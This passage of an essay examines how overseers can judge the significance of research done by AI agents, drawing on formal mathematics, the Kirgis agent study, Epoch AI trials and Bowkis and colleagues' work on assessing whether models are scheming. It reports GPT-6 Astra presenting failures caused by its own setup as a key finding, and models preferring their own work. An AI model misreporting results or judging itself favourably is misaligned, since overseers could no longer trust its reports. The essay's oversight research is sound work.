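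But picking out a file's main result is easier than judging how important that result is. Authors usually write a file to lead up to its main theorem, so that theorem tends to rest on a long chain of results whether or not anyone outside the field cares about it. Mathlib also contains only theorems that someone thought worth including, whereas a program can generate any number of dull ones. An AI system rewarded for high scores could raise them by making its proofs longer.

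The measures were much weaker outside formal libraries. Gangloff tested predictions of which theorems in ordinary papers other researchers would later cite by number. The computed features ranked a cited theorem above an uncited one from the same paper 56.9% of the time, and the language model did so 59.1% of the time. A simpler method, based on whether the authors stated the result in their introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma, was right 62.5% of the time.

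Choosing the right version of a theorem, which a program exploring mathematics has to do constantly, was harder still. Gangloff had a language model write duller variants of real theorems, such as special cases and weaker statements. With clues from the surrounding text removed, the features ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Even this small advantage mostly disappeared when the test used a kind of variant missing from the training data.

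Definitions were hard to judge before anyone had used them. Ranking them by their own features placed the main definitions above others 60.9% of the time, while ranking them by later use did so 67.7% of the time. Weights learned from theorems were right only 52.2% of the time. Gangloff suggests that a program should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by how useful they become.

### Many kinds of good mathematics

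In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), the Fields medallist Terence Tao lists about twenty things the phrase can mean. They include solving a major problem, inventing a technique, unifying earlier results, finding an unexpected connection, explaining a subject clearly and setting a direction for future work. Tao thinks mathematical quality has too many dimensions for any obvious overall ranking, and that a field suffers if its members pursue only one or two of them.

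Gangloff's results are consistent with this, because mathematicians may largely agree on which theorems stand out in a file and still disagree about whether a new technique is worth more than a clear textbook. Many of the merits on Tao's list also belong to a body of work or to its effect on other people, so no measurement of a single theorem and its proof could capture them.

Tao's main example is Szemerédi's theorem, which Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured in 1936. The theorem says that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, also contains evenly spaced runs of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975 using a new tool for dividing large networks into parts whose connections look almost random. The tool became central to the study of networks. Two years later Hillel Furstenberg found a completely different proof using the mathematics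 of systems that change over time, which opened another line of research. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao used Szemerédi's theorem to prove that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of any length. An expert in 1936 could have judged the conjecture to be a hard and attractive problem about whole numbers, but could not have judged the tools and connections that later made it famous.

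## What an overseer loses by checking only correctness

Mathematicians can trust a checked proof while they decide whether it matters. Experiments run by AI agents offer less certainty, because no program can confirm that an experiment supports its conclusion. An overseer can still check whether the references exist and whether the code reproduces the figures. How much the overseer loses by checking only such things depends on how closely they correlate with the qualities these checks miss, and on how researchers respond to being judged this way.

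### Two papers that passed the easy checks

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' results. One question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits, by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments.

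The reviewers rejected both papers, even though the agents did all the engineering and supplied code that reproduced every result. The agents also reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better.

| | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
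|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought the agent had picked its five traits by hand and measured them in a way that might be circular. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then counted words typical of that trait. By the paper's own account, changing the weights worked no better than a rival method, so it was unclear what anyone would gain by changing them.

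Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The agent's alternative was either the same as one published method or part of another, and Nguyen couldn't tell which from the text.

Nguyen's main objection concerns validity, so this isn't a clean case of research that is right but unimportant. An overseer who checked only the references, figures and code would have missed the problem, but one who checked the reasoning could have caught it. If the agent had claimed only that the signals it tried had failed, the paper would have been correct. But it would have told specialists little, because Nguyen already knew from experience that those signals don't work.

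Each agent could send its draft to a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Africa noticed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started again, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

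The AI reviews mentioned many of the problems that the human reviewers considered most serious, but they listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. In terms of the three tests, the agents answered the parts well but failed to combine the answers.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. When they repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made many of the same mistakes, though it did test its ideas on data that had changed in the real world. Stronger models have appeared since then.

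### Correct numbers with the wrong meaning

In its October 2026 round of tests, Epoch AI gave six newer models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Yet Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The share of criteria met is a kind of average, so it can be high even when one unmet criterion makes the whole piece unusable.

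In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An overseer who reran the code would get 22% again and might conclude that the finding was sound.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An overseer therefore can't rely on the model that did the research to identify which of its results matter, or to compare its work fairly with someone else's.

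OpenAI's agents show a similar gap. They now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions, but they are judging their own skill, and one of them doubted that the advantage would last long.

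### What selection loses

A simple model shows how much an overseer can lose by selecting only for validity. Suppose the overseer has many papers and can accept one in ten. Each paper has a validity score *V* and a significance score *S*. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is *r*. Papers with validity *V* then have an average significance of *rV*.

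The top tenth by validity are the papers with *V* above 1.2816. If φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point, their average validity is

φ(1.2816) / 0.1 = 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755.

Their average significance is therefore 1.755*r*. GPT-4o's correctness and significance scores for finance papers had a near-zero correlation. If *r* is similarly small, say 0.05, the overseer gains only about 0.09 standard deviations of significance over picking papers at random.

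Suppose the overseer instead selects papers by a noisy judgement of significance that has a correlation of 0.4 with true significance. The same formula gives 1.755 × 0.4 ≈ 0.70, about eight times as much. The overseer can also combine the two methods, for example by keeping the more valid half of the papers and then accepting the fifth of those judged most significant. The table assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to validity.

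| How the overseer chooses one paper in ten | Average validity | Average significance |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| By validity alone | 1.76 | 0.09 |
| By the noisy judgement alone | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Top half by validity, then top fifth of those by the noisy judgement | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The combined method keeps most of the gain in significance and almost half the gain in validity. It is usually the better choice because an important claim is of little use if it is false.

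A judge with a correlation of 0.4 would pick the more significant of two random papers only 63% of the time, and would often be wrong about papers that people care about. But ranking by validity would pick the more significant paper only 52% of the time, and as with grant panels, a small advantage adds up over many decisions. If an overseer refuses to judge significance because experts disagree about it, the accepted papers will still differ in significance, and the overseer will have had almost no influence on how significant they are.

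Assuming a bell curve may understate the difference, because a few papers can matter far more than the rest. If each standard deviation of significance makes a paper ten times as valuable, papers chosen by the noisy judgement are worth about 3.6 times as much on average as papers chosen at random, while papers chosen by validity are worth 1.2 times as much.

The figure of 0.4 is an assumption, and real judges may do worse. NIH panels' scores had a correlation of about 0.09 with later citations. If a judgement's correlation with significance were that low, the gain would be 0.16, which is still more than 0.09 but may not be worth the reviewers' time. A judgement that correlates negatively with significance would be worse than none. This could happen if a judge were trained on early citations in a field where the most important papers are slow to be cited.

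The comparison also depends on *r*, the correlation between validity and significance. If *r* were above 0.4, selecting for validity alone would beat this judge even on significance. NIH reviewers' scores for approach and significance had a correlation of 0.72, which would give a gain of 1.26. But the same people gave both scores, so 0.72 probably overstates how often well-designed projects are also important. A funder could get a better estimate by having one group of reviewers score methods and another score significance.

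### What happens when researchers respond

The selection model treats the set of papers as fixed, but researchers also change what they work on to suit the people who judge them. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of this, in which a worker divides effort between several tasks that the employer can't measure equally well.

In a simple version, a researcher chooses how much extra effort to put into validity (*v*) and into significance (*s*). Zero is the effort the researcher would make without any reward, out of curiosity or pride, so a negative *s* means less effort than that. The cost to the researcher is

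(*v*² + *s*² + 2*gvs*) / 2.

Here *g* lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, more effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, as when both compete for the same hours.

The overseer pays *b* for each unit of *v* and nothing for *s*. The researcher increases each kind of effort until another unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives two equations:

*b* = *v* + *gs* and 0 = *s* + *gv*.

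Their solution is

*v* = *b* / (1 − *g*²) and *s* = −*gb* / (1 − *g*²).

With *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, effort on validity rises by 1.33 and effort on significance falls by 0.67. For example, the researcher runs a tenth robustness check instead of thinking about whether the question is worth asking. Rewarding validity alone therefore reduces the effort that the researcher would have put into significance without any reward.

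The result reverses when *g* is negative, meaning that effort on one task makes the other easier. *g* could be negative if careful checking often turns up anomalies that lead to better questions. With *g* = −0.5, effort on significance rises by 0.67. If *g* is zero, rewarding validity has no effect on significance.

An overseer could also pay *c* for each unit of effort on significance. Then *s* = (*c* − *gb*) / (1 − *g*²), so in the example a reward of 0.5 is enough to bring *s* back to zero, and *v* falls from 1.33 to 1. But the overseer would have to measure *s*, and with a noisy measure the researcher's pay would depend partly on luck. Holmström and Milgrom show that it can then be better to weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure. If the overseer values effort on significance *w* times as much per unit as effort on validity, the total benefit of rewarding validity, before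 costs, is *b*(1 − *wg*) / (1 − *g*²). When *g* is 0.5, this is negative if *w* exceeds 2.

PLOS ONE offers a rough test of the prediction. Its referees ignore importance, yet its papers get about as many citations as the average paper in their fields, which is some evidence against a large effect. But its authors also wanted to impress employers and funders, who do care about importance. An AI agent trained only to pass checks for correctness would lack that incentive.

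Limited effort doesn't explain what Kirgis and colleagues' agents did either, since they had plenty of budget left. When a reviewer says the evidence doesn't support a claim, a researcher can look for better evidence or claim less, and claiming less is much easier. A reward for surviving such objections would therefore favour modest claims even if extra effort carried no penalty.

### How correct parts can make a wrong whole

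The loss can be much greater when an overseer has to draw one conclusion from many studies. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next AI model is safe to use. This research would produce an overall estimate of the probability that the new model is *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They identify two judgements behind this estimate that people are likely to get wrong without noticing.

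An overseer who checks only correctness can miss, among other things, how relevant a measurement is. Nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so researchers must study substitutes, such as the model's answers in honesty tests, its internal activity, or the behaviour of a weaker model deliberately made deceptive. An outsider could confirm that a model answered honestly in 98% of tests, but this wouldn't show that it would be as honest when it could gain from lying. An overseer who overrates the test will trust the model more than the result justifies. Judging a measurement's relevance is a small-scale judgment of significance, because it means deciding how much one result matters to a larger argument.

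The other judgement is how to combine studies that share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each put the new model through a different test (the numbers here are invented). A safe model always passes. If the tests work, a scheming model passes each one half of the time, independently, so it passes all ten with probability

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

The overseer starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not. After ten passes, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

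But suppose all ten tests rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false. If it is, a scheming model passes every test. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is now

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability that the model is scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. The risk is about ninety times higher than it first seemed, although every study reported its result correctly. A hundred more tests based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

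Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this problem worse. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and they can write too many papers for anyone to trace each one back to its assumptions. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

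Most sciences can recover from such errors because later experiments expose them, but a developer who trusts a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The argument is theoretical, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen. However, GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI was a small example of a correct measurement that led to a wrong conclusion.

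### Two possible ways out

*Scalable oversight* methods help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. They include Ought's factored evaluation and debate between AI systems. In some forms of debate, the two sides narrow their disagreement to one step, and a person checks only that step. This works well for a chain of deductions, because one false step breaks the chain. Bowkis and colleagues object that a safety assessment is made up of probabilities that depend on each other, unlike a chain of deductions.

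Debate might still help with the ten tests. An opponent who noticed that they all rely on one theory could point this out, and the overseer could check the claim by reading the studies. Engineers who assess the safety of other systems can already draw networks showing which conclusions depend on the same assumptions. Debate and these networks work only for assumptions that somebody has noticed, and the overseer still has to decide how likely the theory is to be false.

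Another option is to reduce the amount of evidence to combine. An agent could choose the few most important papers, but then the overseer must trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents instead write a small set of new studies that summarise what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Its accuracy would show how much of the original findings the summary had kept, though a faithful summary of mistaken research would also score well.

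The other approach relies on *generalisation*. Developers train a model on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then ask it to design a better test. Some skills do transfer this way. Tong and colleagues' judge, for instance, was trained on citations and also became better at predicting referees' scores. But they could confirm this because the referees' scores existed. If the existing honesty tests don't really measure honesty, a model could learn to predict their results perfectly and still be bad at designing a better test, and nobody would have a score that showed this.

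Bowkis and colleagues therefore want either a theory that predicts when skills will transfer or a better way to evaluate the hard tasks directly. They suggest practising on questions that experts can judge but other people can't, and on finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen. Kirgis and colleagues' method supplies both kinds of material. Their AI reviewer correctly rejected every draft, which might mean it can recognise good research, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Giving it the original authors' papers as well, without saying who wrote which, would help distinguish the two. Hong found that models prefer their own output, which is a reason to expect the reviewer to have trouble with this test.

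### Questions that can rule work out

Without any of these methods, a non-expert can still check some conditions that significant work normally has to meet. A clear failure is a good reason to reject the work, but passing does little to show that the work is significant.

| Question | How a non-expert can check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is it new? | Ask a specialist for the closest earlier work and compare the two | The same idea may exist under another name |
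| What would someone do differently because of it? | Ask the authors to name a decision or a further study that it would change | The change may be trivial |
| Who would use it? | Ask the authors for a name, then ask that person | One willing user doesn't show wide demand |

The programme officer handling *Pooled Testing for Private Wells* could have asked the authors which county would use the method, then called that county's water department. The department would have mentioned the law on certificates, which the six checks of correctness missed. The officer would not have needed to know any chemistry. Asking only the authors is not enough, because anyone can write a sentence about possible applications, and a language model can write hundreds.

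Questions like these can't rank the surviving papers. A trial that could save a health service millions and a slightly better label for sample bottles may each be new and have a willing user. A non-expert can look up a ranking only where specialists have already made one, as they have for some open problems in mathematics.

In the selection model, suppose the questions worked perfectly and removed the 30 least significant papers out of every 100. If the overseer then chose ten of the remaining 70 by lottery, their average significance would be 0.50, far higher than the 0.09 from ranking by validity but lower than the 0.70 from the noisy judgement. Using the noisy judgement to choose among the 70 would raise the average to about 0.8.

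Real questions also rule out some good work. If each of three questions wrongly rules out 5% of significant papers, and the mistakes are independent, together they rule out 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of those papers. Polanyi and Russell could not think of a use for relativity, which suggests that the losses would be worst in basic research. A rural health foundation can reasonably insist on a named user, because a method that no county will adopt is useless to it. A mathematics institute would do better to ask which other mathematicians want the result, and to make exceptions when none do yet.
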